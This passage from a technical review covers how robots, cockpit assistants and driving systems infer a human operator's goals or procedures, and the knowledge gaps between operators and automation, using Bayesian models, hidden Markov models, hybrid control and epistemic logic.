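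One way to allow for a goal other than A or B is to add a "something else" candidate, under which every input is equally probable. If this candidate has a prior of 0.10 and A and B have 0.45 each, the probability of "something else" is 0.03 after the three left inputs, 0.57 after the three pushes up and 0.83 after a fourth push up. Another way is to estimate $\beta$ from the inputs, separately for each goal. Over the first six inputs, the best-fitting $\beta$ is exactly zero for A and negative for B, which means the operator is no better than random at pursuing A and worse than random at pursuing B.

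Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, developed a robot that returns control to the user when none of the intents it knows explains their input. The robot then observes without interfering while the user does the task, learns the new intent and adds it to its list. In a case study and a user study, the method maintained its performance when the robot already knew the intent and outperformed earlier methods when it did not.

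A poor fit has other possible causes. The operator may be tired, new to the joystick, or steering around an obstacle the computer has not detected. Handing back control is reasonable in most of these cases, though perhaps not for a tired operator who needs the help. Learning a "new goal" from clumsy movements would be a mistake. A good fit doesn't guarantee that the list of goals is complete, either. During the first three left inputs, A explains the behaviour as well as any goal could, so no test on those inputs can reveal C. The robot can distinguish them only when the routes to A and C separate, and by then it may already be helping the operator towards the wrong goal.

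### Helping before the goal is certain

A simple robot waits until one goal is probable enough and then helps with that goal. In a cluttered scene it may hardly help, because the inputs for neighbouring objects differ only near the end. The robot can instead help with all the goals at once, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Hauser described a system of this kind in 2013, for costs based on squared distance. Javdani and colleagues extended the approach to other costs in 2015 using hindsight optimisation, an existing method for planning under uncertainty.

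They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the only hidden state is the operator's goal. An exact solution would have to consider everything that future inputs might reveal, which is generally impossible to compute. Hindsight optimisation assumes instead that the goal will become known at the next step. The robot's best action $a$ is then the one with the lowest average cost:

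$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(x,u,a)$$

$C_g$ is the cost of taking the action now and then acting optimally to reach goal $g$. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues calculated this cost as if the operator would let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish.

Suppose the robot's hand is some way back from A and B. Moving straight towards A carries no penalty if the operator wants A and a penalty of one unit if the operator wants B. Moving forward between them carries a penalty of 0.3 units either way. When the robot's estimated probability that the operator wants A is 0.50, heading for A has an average penalty of 0.5, so the robot moves forward. One left input raises the probability to 0.73. The average penalty for heading for A falls to 0.27, which is below 0.3, so the robot turns towards A. A robot that waited for 90% confidence would not have moved until the third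 input.

The method assumes the goal is about to become known, so it never acts just to find out what the goal is. That would be a serious weakness in some problems, but Javdani and colleagues argue that it suits this one because the operator supplies information continuously and would probably be frustrated if the robot moved the hand just to see how they reacted.

Ten people who had experience in robotics but had not used the system tested hindsight optimisation. Each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm, once with hindsight optimisation and once with a blending method, which predicted a single goal and blended in more help as the robot's hand approached an object. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster and needed significantly less joystick movement, yet people tended to prefer blending. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to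 7 for hindsight optimisation, although this was not statistically significant with so few participants. People felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant said they were a little faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

The recordings help to explain the split. Some of those who liked the new method let the robot control most of the movement and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done had it known the true goal, and the operator's inputs would still sometimes have opposed it. Better goal inference would not have removed that conflict, because the robot's way of reaching the goal was not the one the operator wanted.

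The 2017 paper added a harder task, in which 23 people lined up a fork on a robot arm with one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so users had to keep switching between three control modes. A method that waited for a confident prediction helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold. Participants picked up the right bite significantly more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or unaided control, though the difference from blending only just reached significance ($p = 0.0498$). This time they also preferred hindsight optimisation. People seem more willing to give up some control when the task is hard without help.

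In another experiment, a person wrapped gift boxes while the robot stamped others. With hindsight optimisation, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot, but results for total time were mixed. Once a predict-then-act robot had predicted the person's goal with confidence, it could use a better motion planner and move faster.

Other researchers have since tested hindsight optimisation. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes an automatic search for scenarios in which shared autonomy using hindsight optimisation performs badly. Such a search can find awkward arrangements of objects and inputs that a study with three objects on a table would miss.

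### Adding gaze

A joystick gives little information at the start of a movement, when the same push could lead to several objects. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze may reveal the goal sooner. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso et al., 2026) combines gaze and movement in a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates its estimate of a hidden variable as new observations arrive. Here, the hidden variable is which of six items in a container the operator wants.

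An eye tracker on the monitor records where the operator is looking. The software discards the rapid jumps between objects, during which people see little, and keeps only gazes that last at least 100 milliseconds and move at less than 30 degrees a second. For each item, the software multiplies the previous belief that it is the operator's goal by the probabilities of the observed movement and the observed gaze, then smooths the result to reduce the effect of any single noisy reading.

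The entropy of the belief determines how much the robot does. It is scaled to be 1 when all six items are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. A controller that plans ten steps ahead gives the operator's command a weight equal to the entropy and gives the remaining weight to moving towards the probable items. If one item has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, the entropy is 0.27, so the operator's command still has about a quarter of the weight.

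Twenty people used the system to pick items from the container in a set order. The belief in one item reached 90% after 2.60 seconds on average, and retrieving an item took 4.40 seconds. Retrieval took 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two earlier methods that relied on the distance to the objects. The slowest method often pulled the arm towards the wrong item because the items were close together. The new system was rated no better than the faster of the two older methods for control, predictability and understanding of intentions. That older method left the operator in full control until the hand was near a target specified in advance.

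The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from gaze. Genua and colleagues plan to compare their model with a version that uses movement alone. Their model multiplies the two probabilities as if gaze and movement were independent once the goal is fixed. But an operator who looks at the wrong item may also drift towards it, and the model would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

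### Taking the goals from the scene

All the systems so far start with a list of goals. GUIDER (Global User Intent Dual-phase Estimation for Robots) makes its own list from a camera image. In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested the grasping part of the system. Software finds the parts of the scene that stand out, separates them into objects and removes anything too close to the table surface, such as a paper label. It then checks which regions the gripper could grasp. Each remaining region becomes a candidate goal with a starting probability, which rises or falls as the robot's hand moves.

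Kenny and colleagues recorded one operator remotely controlling a robot arm to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings, then replayed the recordings to GUIDER at their original speed. The true target was among the candidates in all 20 steps. On average, GUIDER settled on it 3.7 seconds after probability tracking began and 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. After that, its top candidate was correct 96.4% of the time. The lowest result was 67.4%, for one of three small, similar tea bags lying close together.

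The 3.7 seconds exclude image processing, which took almost five seconds, and the operator held the arm still for ten seconds before each step to allow for it. The researchers identified the moment of prediction afterwards, when they knew the true target, whereas a robot working live would have to judge when its top candidate was reliable without knowing the true target. In three steps, the top candidate was correct from the start, before any movement could have provided evidence. One of these was the tea bag that GUIDER later kept losing, so that early success may have been luck. GUIDER's lead over the operator was also long partly because people work slowly through cameras and a joystick under cautious speed limits. The operator took between 23 and 96 seconds to try a grasp.

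GUIDER reduces the problem of the missing goal but does not remove it. Its list of candidate goals stays fixed during each episode, so it omits any object placed on the table after the picture was taken. It also omits goals other than grasping, such as pushing a box aside. If the operator had such a goal, GUIDER would still assign a high probability to one of the graspable objects.

### Vision-language models

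Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can identify goals that nobody listed in advance. CASPER, a 2025 system, uses one to guess what the operator wants and proposes a matching skill, which the robot carries out only if the operator confirms. A system could instead let the model's confidence determine what the robot does, but this is safe only if that confidence reflects how often the model is right.

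Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, predicts people's next actions. Given first-person videos of people in kitchens, the model listed the ten most likely next actions before the action began. Because its answers vary, they queried it five times for each video and combined the lists in several ways. On one set of videos, the top prediction was right 15 to 16% of the time, and the true action was in the list 40 to 49% of the time. On a larger and more varied set, the figures were about 3% and 11 to 12%.

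The confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For a single list, the two differed by about 25 percentage points on average. Using the level of agreement among the five runs as the confidence increased the gap to 60 points, since a model can make the same mistake in every run. In one example, a person was about to close a fridge. With the same confidence threshold, one way of combining the lists would have led a robot to ask about three actions, including the right one, while another would have left only "remove food", which was wrong.

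Larger models may do better, and answering an open-ended question about the next action in a kitchen is much harder than choosing between a few known tasks. Three of the same researchers later tried the easier problem in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026). They trained a vision-language model on 400 demonstrations and had it score five instructions, such as putting the blue block in the bin. It identified the right one about 79% of the time, but its top guess was unstable, switching 24 times in one recording.

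They steadied it with a Bayesian filter. Before each update, the filter assumes a 90% chance that the operator still has the same goal and a 2.5% chance of a change to each of the other four. A belief of 0.95 therefore drops to 0.86 before the filter takes the next image into account, which allows for the operator changing their mind. Javdani and colleagues' model instead assumes that the goal stays fixed. The filter reduced the number of switches in the recording from 24 to 2. Across the tests, it reduced the rate of wrong switches from 3.84% to 1.05%, with almost no change in accuracy.

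The filter also made the model overconfident, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.6 to 17.3 percentage points. This is probably because successive images are nearly identical, so the filter counts much the same evidence repeatedly. A computer would make the same mistake if it treated every reading of a held joystick as a separate decision. Du, Bowman and Zhang also note that the filter can delay the response to a real change of goal.

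They then compared four ways of controlling a small robot arm with twelve people. When the robot's share of control depended mainly on confidence in the operator's intent, people completed 44% of the tasks, compared with 83% without help. The robot often inferred the goal correctly but could not carry out the task well, and its high confidence gave it enough control to interfere. When its share of control also depended on how consistent its planned movements were, the success rate rose to 92%. Everyone did the unaided trials first, so practice may partly explain the small advantage over unaided control, but it cannot explain the drop to 44%.

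### When the operator responds to the help

Goal inference assumes that the operator's inputs show what the operator wants. Once the robot starts to help, those inputs also show what the operator thinks of the help.

The simplest form of this problem arises when the computer attributes the robot's movements to the operator. Many methods reduce computation by using only the hand's starting and current positions. Suppose the operator pushes left once, which raises the belief in A to 0.73, and the robot then moves two more steps left by itself. Such a method attributes all three steps to the operator and raises the belief to 0.95, so the robot's own movements have increased its belief in A. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback and avoid it by counting only the operator's inputs.

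That solves only part of the problem, because the inputs also change. An operator who wants A but finds the arm too fast may push right to slow it down. Under the formula, each push counts as evidence for B, and two pushes lower the belief in A from 0.95 to 0.73. Another operator may see that the robot is heading for A and let go of the stick. In Javdani and colleagues' system, the belief doesn't change when there is no input, though letting go may be quite informative. If 80% of operators who want A would let go at this point, compared with 20% of those who want B, the belief in A should rise from 0.73 to 0.92.

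An operator who slightly preferred B may also give in and accept A because the robot is already moving toward it. The estimate then becomes correct only because the robot acted on it, and anyone judging the inference by successful grasps would count it as correct.

To deal with this, the model must replace $P(u \mid x, g)$ with $P(u \mid x, g, a)$, the probability of an input given both the goal and the help. That requires data on how people respond to assistance, and the 2015 study showed that their responses vary. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such adaptation. They describe work by Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimates each user's adaptability during the task, defined as the probability that the user changes goals in response to the robot. The calculation becomes intractable when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm. Assistance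 games go further and treat the operator and robot as two players who each take account of the other.

The problem also affects how far the recent results generalise. No assistance was active when Kenny and colleagues made their recordings, so GUIDER has not yet been tested with an operator who is reacting to its guesses. In Genua and colleagues' experiment, the robot was helping while the system inferred the goal. They describe the movement evidence sometimes as the operator's command and sometimes as the robot's motion. If it includes the robot's own motion, some of the confidence reached in 2.60 seconds may come from positive feedback. Even if it does not, an arm moving towards an item may draw the operator's gaze, which the system would then count as further evidence that the operator wants the item.

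## Inferring which procedure or manoeuvre the operator is carrying out

Pilots, drivers and controllers often intend a whole procedure rather than a single movement like reaching for a cup. The steps take seconds or minutes and follow a partly fixed order. A pilot performing a go-around (abandoning a landing to try again) pushes the throttle forward, raises the nose, retracts the flaps in stages and raises the landing gear. No single action reveals the whole procedure, since a pilot who pushes the throttle forward on the approach may only be correcting a low airspeed.

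An operator who has begun a procedure will probably continue to its next step, which makes later actions easier to predict. But pilots also interrupt one task for another and come back to it, and the same action can belong to several procedures. Software that infers a pilot's current procedure therefore has to combine evidence from successive actions while allowing that the pilot may have changed procedures between them.

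### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model does this, with the procedures as its hidden states. It needs a prior for each procedure, transition probabilities for moving from one procedure to another between steps, and observation probabilities for each action under each procedure. After each action, the software revises its belief in every procedure $j$ with the forward update:

$$b_t(j) \propto P(o_t \mid j)\sum_i P(j \mid i)\, b_{t-1}(i)$$

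Here $b_{t-1}(i)$ is the belief in procedure $i$ after the previous action, and $o_t$ is the new action. The sum carries the old beliefs forward one step and allows for a switch of procedure. The rest is Bayes' rule, with the final rescaling left out of the formula. Du, Bowman and Zhang's filter for the robot arm has the same form, with a 10% chance of a new goal at each update.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is on its approach and the prior for a go-around is 0.05. At each step there is a 0.05 chance of switching from a continued approach to a go-around or back. Before the next action, the belief in a go-around is therefore 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The pilot then pushes the throttle forward, which has a probability of 0.8 in a go-around and 0.1 in a continued approach:

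$$\frac{0.095 \times 0.8}{0.095 \times 0.8 + 0.905 \times 0.1} = 0.46$$

Allowing for another possible switch hardly changes this figure because it is already close to one half. Next, the pilot raises the landing gear, with a probability of 0.7 in a go-around and 0.02 in a continued approach:

$$\frac{0.46 \times 0.7}{0.46 \times 0.7 + 0.54 \times 0.02} = 0.97$$

The switching probability matters most after a long, uneventful approach. It keeps the belief in a go-around at 0.05 or higher before each new action. Otherwise, each routine action would push that belief closer to zero, and the software would be slow to detect a real go-around.

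This small model makes little use of the order of the actions. If the pilot raised the gear before pushing the throttle forward, which would be a dangerous way to start a go-around, the final belief would still be 0.96. To make the order count, a designer has to divide the procedure into several hidden states, such as "go-around, before gear up" and "go-around, after gear up", and estimate more probabilities.

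### How long a procedure lasts

In a hidden Markov model, as in the Markov chain for attention, the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the state has already lasted. If the chance of leaving a procedure is 0.05 at every step, the average procedure lasts 20 steps, but the most likely duration is one step. A procedure is about as likely to end after one step as to last more than 60. In *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, an MIT thesis on people who supervise unmanned vehicles, Boussemart (2011) regards this as a major shortcoming, particularly for work under time pressure.

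A semi-Markov model gives each hidden state its own distribution of durations. If a checklist nearly always takes 15 to 25 steps, the model can make a switch very unlikely at step 3 and very likely at step 24. It can therefore predict both which procedure will come next and when it should begin, and it makes it easy to detect when an operator has stayed in one state for far too long.

Modelling durations explicitly makes a semi-Markov model much larger than an ordinary hidden Markov model. With eight hidden states and a separate probability for every duration up to ten minutes, in one-second steps, the model has 4,800 extra parameters to learn. Boussemart's larger single-operator data set contained only 3,420 events. One of his remedies is to describe the durations with a few smooth curves, which need far fewer parameters. In his results, semi-Markov models provided useful timing information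 about single operators, while ordinary hidden Markov models handled the added complexity of teams better.

### Learning procedures from recordings

The European project A-PiMod aimed to build a virtual crew member for airliners. The system would have to recognise what the pilots were doing, partly to detect conflicts between their intentions and the automation's. In *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems*, Suck and Fortmann (2016) describe the hidden Markov model they developed for this purpose. Six professional crews flew scenarios of about 15 minutes in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center, starting from the descent with the autopilot on. An expert then labelled the recordings with eight tasks, such as "set flaps" and "change heading". The label "monitor" meant that the crew was doing none of the other seven.

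Because the data were labelled, Suck and Fortmann could train the model mostly by counting how often one task followed another and how often pilots used each control during each task. They adjusted the counts so that a change of task missing from the training data would still have a small probability. They kept two of the eight usable recordings for testing. The model's most probable task was wrong for 0.69% of the data points, and for 0.39% when they excluded periods of monitoring.

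These error rates are very low, but the tasks were easy to tell apart. A pilot who moves the flap lever is almost certainly setting the flaps, and Suck and Fortmann attribute the result to how closely the actions determined the tasks. One scenario included a go-around, but this was not among the eight tasks, so the model could at best identify parts of it, such as setting thrust and changing altitude. The model also recognised tasks slightly after their labelled start, possibly because the expert could see a pilot reaching for a control. The researchers planned to add more complex tasks, which they expected might reduce accuracy.

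Boussemart trained his models on unlabelled data. The training algorithm starts with random probabilities, estimates which hidden states could have produced the recorded actions, adjusts the probabilities to fit and repeats. Because the result depends on the starting point, he typically used 10,000 random starts. He then chose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

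The first of his two single-operator data sets came from StrikeView, a planning program in which ten students matched missiles to missions, producing 2,050 interface events. The second came from RESCHU, a simulation in which 48 people each supervised a group of unmanned aerial and underwater vehicles for ten minutes. The best StrikeView model had five hidden states and the best RESCHU model had eight. According to the RESCHU model, people tended to alternate between selecting a vehicle on the map and dealing with its target, and to work with one type of vehicle for a while before switching to another.

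These states are statistical patterns, which Boussemart named afterwards based on the actions they produced. One StrikeView state, for example, produced "browse a group of data items" 91% of the time. Browsing took up two states, one leading to the other, so the model could represent that people usually browsed at least twice in a row. The mouse-click data cannot establish whether such a state matches anything the operator would call an intention.

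He tested how well the models predicted the next action, using a score on which 50 represents chance and 100 a perfect prediction. The score gives 100 points when the actual action was the model's first choice, 90 when it was the second, and so on down to the fifth. StrikeView scored 88.11 and RESCHU 83.01, but these are not percentages of correct predictions, since a model whose first choice was always wrong and second choice always right would score 90. A good ranking may be enough for the intended use, which is to alert a supervisor when an operator behaves unusually. French, Cummings and colleagues (2024) later applied such models to detecting when operators have become experts, in *Determining Novice and Expert Status in Human–Automation Interaction Through Hidden Markov Models*.

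Recognition is harder when the evidence is the aircraft's path rather than a series of button presses. The undergraduate thesis *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (Grace, 2021) used a library of manoeuvres and an algorithm that finds the most probable sequence of hidden states for a whole flight. The algorithm recovered the intended path from computer-generated flights, except when two manoeuvres were very similar. With human pilots, its output followed what the aircraft did but matched the intended manoeuvres poorly. A pilot who flies a turn badly may produce the path of a different manoeuvre, so the path alone can't show which one the pilot meant. *Automated Flight Manoeuver Recognition for Intelligent Flight Simulators* reports about 96% accuracy with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. However, its training data came from flight tests and simulated manoeuvres,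 and is probably cleaner than data from ordinary flights.

### Comparing actions with a standard sequence

Recordings of real cockpits are scarce, but the procedures are usually written down. *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025) uses standard sequences for five flight tasks, including a landing in low visibility and a diversion around bad weather. Ten graduate students with experience of these tasks clicked 46 on-screen buttons that represented cockpit controls. They performed part of a sequence, inserted actions that did not belong, or did the steps in an unusual but logical order. This produced 450 samples.

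The model scores each task on how many of the actions are unique to it, how much of its standard sequence they cover, and how closely their order matches that sequence. A weighted sum of these three scores identified the right task in 88.89% of samples. The coverage and unique-action scores each achieved 87.78% alone, and the order score achieved about 79%.

The order score's poor performance is surprising, because order seems to define a procedure. The study attributes this to the score's dependence on similar ordering, which makes the score fragile. The formula counts an action only if it occupies the same position in both sequences, so one extra button press would put every later action out of place. A more tolerant measure of order might do better. The tasks also shared many steps. Weather avoidance and threat identification were 68% similar, so a short extract could fit both.

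The model deliberately ignores the time between actions, so it can handle both slow and fast operators but loses timing information that a semi-Markov model would use. The students knew which task they were meant to perform, and the study does not report testing the chosen weights on separate data. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with professional pilots who change their minds during a flight.

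### Staying safe under every remaining intention

Once software has a probability for each procedure, it can simply act on the most probable one. This is reasonable when a mistake does little harm, such as when a display brings up the go-around checklist too early, but it can be dangerous at an intersection. If another driver has a 90% chance of braking, a car that acts on the most probable intention drives on, and it may be too late to stop in the one case in ten when the other driver accelerates.

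A hybrid system combines continuous motion, such as changes in position and speed, with a discrete mode that determines how the motion develops. In research on hidden-mode hybrid systems, the hidden mode is the driver's intention, not a state of the automation. The software rules out intentions that are inconsistent with the motion so far and intervenes only when it must to stay safe under all those that remain.

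Verma and Del Vecchio (2011), in *A Hybrid Control Approach*, tested this with scale vehicles on two circular paths that shared a section. A person drove one vehicle by remote control with a steering wheel and pedals, and a computer controlled the other. The computer therefore had to infer the intention of another vehicle's driver, although a driver-assistance system could keep a similar list for its own driver.

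Five people first drove the vehicle, braking or accelerating on instruction. Acceleration averaged 350.5 mm/s² in the accelerating trials and −282.7 mm/s² in the braking trials. Verma and Del Vecchio allowed three standard deviations on either side of each average to cover differences between drivers. The software rules out braking if the average acceleration is above about 37 mm/s², and rules out accelerating if it is below about −68 mm/s². Between these values, it keeps both possibilities. It waits two seconds after the driver passes the decision point before ruling anything out.

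For each set of remaining intentions, the software calculates the capture set, which contains the positions and speeds from which the automated vehicle may be unable to avoid a collision. The vehicle is unrestricted outside that set, but at the edge it brakes or accelerates fully to stay out. While both intentions remain, the capture set has to allow for both the hardest braking and the hardest acceleration. When the motion rules one out, the set shrinks and the vehicle has more freedom. A vehicle that was safe under both intentions is still safe under the one that remains.

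Eight other people then drove the vehicle and were told to try to cause a collision by braking or accelerating as soon as they passed the decision point. The automated vehicle had to avoid a collision 97 times. It entered the capture set three times and collided once, which Verma and Del Vecchio report as a success rate of 96.9%. The software classified the driver as accelerating 102 times and as braking 45 times, and it left both possibilities open nine times. All these results were correct. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to communication delays, which the model omitted.

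*Safety Control of Hidden Mode Hybrid Systems* (Verma and Del Vecchio, 2011) sets out the theory behind the method and shows that, under suitable assumptions, the software can treat the list of remaining intentions as a fully known state. But the guarantee holds only for drivers who behave as the model allows. In the experiment, the model assumed that a driver would not change their mind after the decision point, and the instructions made such a change unlikely. A real driver who brakes, sees a gap and accelerates could return to an intention that the software has already ruled out.

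Keeping every intention may also make the car stop for drivers who were going to give way. One compromise is to drop an intention when its probability falls below a threshold, which is 0.15 in an intersection example in *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The controller rejected a left turn at once because the other car was in the wrong lane for it, and identified the actual right turn after about 3.4 seconds. With this threshold, the car could stop guarding against an intention that still had a 14% probability, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

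Other researchers have described intentions in more detail than braking or accelerating. *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (2015) gives each intention its own rule for controlling the car and makes switches between intentions depend on the surrounding traffic. In *Safety Hybrid Control with Intention Inference for Semi-autonomous Cyber-Physical Transportation Systems*, Yong proposes intentions that each allow infinitely many ways of driving. For instance, a driver who has not noticed the other car might do almost anything, but their actions will be unrelated to that car's movements. *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems* (2016) uses inattentive, malicious and cautious drivers as its example. When the evidence cannot distinguish between two intentions, Yong aims to always keep the true one among the candidates.

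As with the robot arm's goals, the system needs a separate way to handle an intention that isn't on its list. *Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion* (2024) presents a control method that limits the risk from listed intentions, even when other drivers are hostile, and recommends a worst-case response, such as an emergency stop, for anything else. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft on its final approach has no equivalent response, so a complete list is even more important for aircraft.

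### Asking operators beforehand

Two pilots can carry out the same go-around for different reasons and with different priorities. One may be short of fuel and want the quickest route back to the runway, while the other would accept a longer route to avoid a storm. If their first actions are identical, a model trained on actions cannot distinguish the two pilots until their routes diverge. An assistant that identifies only the go-around could suggest a route that one of them would reject.

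Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, argues that research has concentrated on what operators intend to do and neglected how they want it done. He criticises earlier cockpit assistants for assuming that operators want to reach their goals by the methods the designers built in. His framework, Operationalized Intent, consists of a ranked set of quality goals and a list of constraints on how the work may be done. For the two pilots, the quality goals might include saving fuel and avoiding turbulence, and a constraint might be a minimum distance from the storm.

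The designer studies the work, the operators and the software in advance to identify the possible goals, and records which situations change the goals' order of importance. Software then estimates the current order during the task. Schneider tested this with people operating a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, using events meant to change their priorities, and treated the operators' own rankings as the correct answers. He reports that an existing algorithm for predicting rankings estimated the operators' priorities with acceptable accuracy, but the threshold for "acceptable" was a rule of thumb. The result suggests that the idea is feasible, but does not establish that a team works better when software has the estimate.

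A Swedish interview study of future fighter operations shows how much priorities can differ. The participants were four experienced fighter pilots, an operator of unmanned aircraft and two specialists in unmanned operations. Each played a pilot on a reconnaissance mission with an uncrewed wingman, and the interviewer introduced events such as a planned transfer of control and an unexpected loss of the data link. The researchers sorted the answers into six levels, from the person's understanding of the situation, through goals, values and plans, down to individual activities and physical equipment.

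Participants described much the same intent for the transfer of control, with a standard procedure and checks on the wingman's identity and condition. After the link loss, they would all first try to restore the connection, but they disagreed about what to do if that failed. Three pilots and the operator would continue the mission as long as the wingman kept to its search plan. The two specialists would abort it and have the wingman land, or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground. The remaining pilot would consider destroying the wingman to protect the information on board.

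The attempts to restore the link would look the same in every case, so an action-based model could not predict which of these responses would follow. The interviews reveal the priorities behind them and what would make pilots change their plans, even for an event that has never occurred in the recordings. Seven participants are too few to establish how common each response is among pilots, and people may act differently in flight from how they say they would. The study also identified what a synthetic wingman would need to know, but did not test whether software could infer it.

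Interviews could supply the candidate intentions and the priors, for instance that a pilot who prioritises safety on the ground is likely to abort after a link loss. The system would still need to observe the pilot's actions to infer which procedure is under way at a given moment, and the forward update could revise the priors as the pilot acts.

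## What each side knows that the other does not

An information asymmetry exists when one side knows something relevant to the decision that the other does not. In a semi-autonomous system, it can concern the goal, the state of the world, the automation's mode and logic, or what each side believes about the other. The Swedish interviews, for example, revealed priorities that software could not have inferred from the pilots' first actions. Operators lack information too, since the automation may be in a mode they are unaware of or have readings they cannot see.

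### Four asymmetries

The operator usually knows the goal, but the automation has to infer it. When a person moves a robot arm to get a cup, for example, the robot receives only the joystick inputs.

Either side may know more about the physical surroundings. The driver may see a pothole that the camera misses, while radar may measure the speed of the car ahead better than the driver can judge it. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) distinguishes physical facts that sensors miss, for instance because of a blocked view, from other drivers' intentions and aggressiveness, which software can only infer. In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019), a car fills gaps in its sensor data by using human drivers' actions as evidence about its surroundings, assuming that people mostly act sensibly given what they see. A lane-keeping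 system could likewise treat a firm swerve by the driver as evidence of an obstacle.

The operator knows the automation's mode and logic only from displays, manuals and experience. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone directing the robot may skip these steps as unnecessary and make it topple over. Such a gap in the operator's knowledge can be fatal in an aircraft, as it was in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

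Each side's beliefs about the other can also be wrong. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out that people predict what a robot will do just as the robot predicts what they will do. A driver might not brake for a cyclist because they believe the car has detected the cyclist, while the car doesn't brake because its software assumes that an attentive driver would do so if necessary. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article for the Australian Army, calls such beliefs nested estimates. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes earlier work in which a robot simulated various beliefs and goals to find those that best explained a person's unexpected action.

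### Knowledge as what an agent can rule out

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, describe such gaps with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. The operator $h$, the automation $a$ and the environment $e$ each have a local state, which for the operator and the automation contains all the information available to them at that moment. Together, the three local states form a global state $g = (s_e, s_h, s_a)$. If an agent $i$ has the same local state in $g$ and $g'$, it cannot tell them apart, written $g \sim_i g'$. Leaving aside the notation for time, the definition of knowledge is:

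$$K_i\,\varphi \text{ is true in } g \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every } g' \text{ with } g \sim_i g'$$

"The pilot knows that the autopilot is in climb" is written $K_h\,\text{climb}$. This is true only if the pilot's information rules out every other mode, so a correct guess is not enough. Similarly, when the brake-fluid warning light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level only if the light cannot fail. Saying that a machine "knows" something means that its local state rules out the alternatives. Formulas can be nested, so $K_a K_h\,\text{climb}$ means that the autopilot knows that the pilot knows it is in climb.

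A simplified, invented autopilot shows how missing information can lead to opposed actions even when the goals agree. The aircraft is climbing through 9,700 feet, and the pilot and the autopilot both have a target of 10,000 feet. In capture mode, the autopilot levels off by itself along a calculated curve. In climb mode, it keeps climbing until the pilot pushes the nose down. The display reads "autopilot on, 10,000" in both modes, and the pilot does not remember which one is active. The two possible global states are

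$$g_1 = (9{,}700 \text{ ft},\ \text{"on, 10,000"},\ \text{capture}), \qquad g_2 = (9{,}700 \text{ ft},\ \text{"on, 10,000"},\ \text{climb}).$$

The middle entry, which is the pilot's local state, is the same in both, so $g_1 \sim_h g_2$. In $g_1$, $K_a\,\text{capture}$ is true and $K_h\,\text{capture}$ is false. The pilot has to choose one action without knowing which column of this table applies:

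| | Capture mode | Climb mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot leaves the controls alone | Aircraft levels off at 10,000 feet | Aircraft climbs past 10,000 feet |
| Pilot pushes the nose down | Autopilot pulls the nose up against the pilot | Aircraft levels off at 10,000 feet |

Climbing too high could bring the aircraft close to other traffic, so the pilot pushes the nose down. If the autopilot is in capture mode, the push takes the aircraft below the calculated curve, and the autopilot raises the nose to return to it. The pilot would expect the nose to stay high in climb mode, and so pushes harder.

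Adding the word "capture" to the display would help, because the pilot's local state would then differ between $g_1$ and $g_2$. $K_h\,\text{capture}$ would be true in $g_1$, and the pilot could leave the controls alone. Better goal inference would not help, because the autopilot already has the right altitude.

### When training cannot close the gap

This definition of knowledge fits people poorly. It implies that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. It also requires everything an agent knows to be true, so it cannot describe a pilot who is certain that the system is in one mode when it is in another.

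Moses and Shamo add a second knowledge operator, $\hat K_h$, for bounded knowledge. It starts with what the displays show, adds the conclusions that a trained person draws automatically, and then applies a fixed list of deductions once. The result may be false. Moses and Shamo call the human operator's knowledge sound if everything in it is true, and adequate if it is sound and the human also recognises every unacceptable state. A pilot's knowledge is inadequate, for example, if the only landing-gear light comes on when the gear is up. The light is off both when the wheels are locked down and when they are still moving, so the pilot cannot tell whether it is safe to land.

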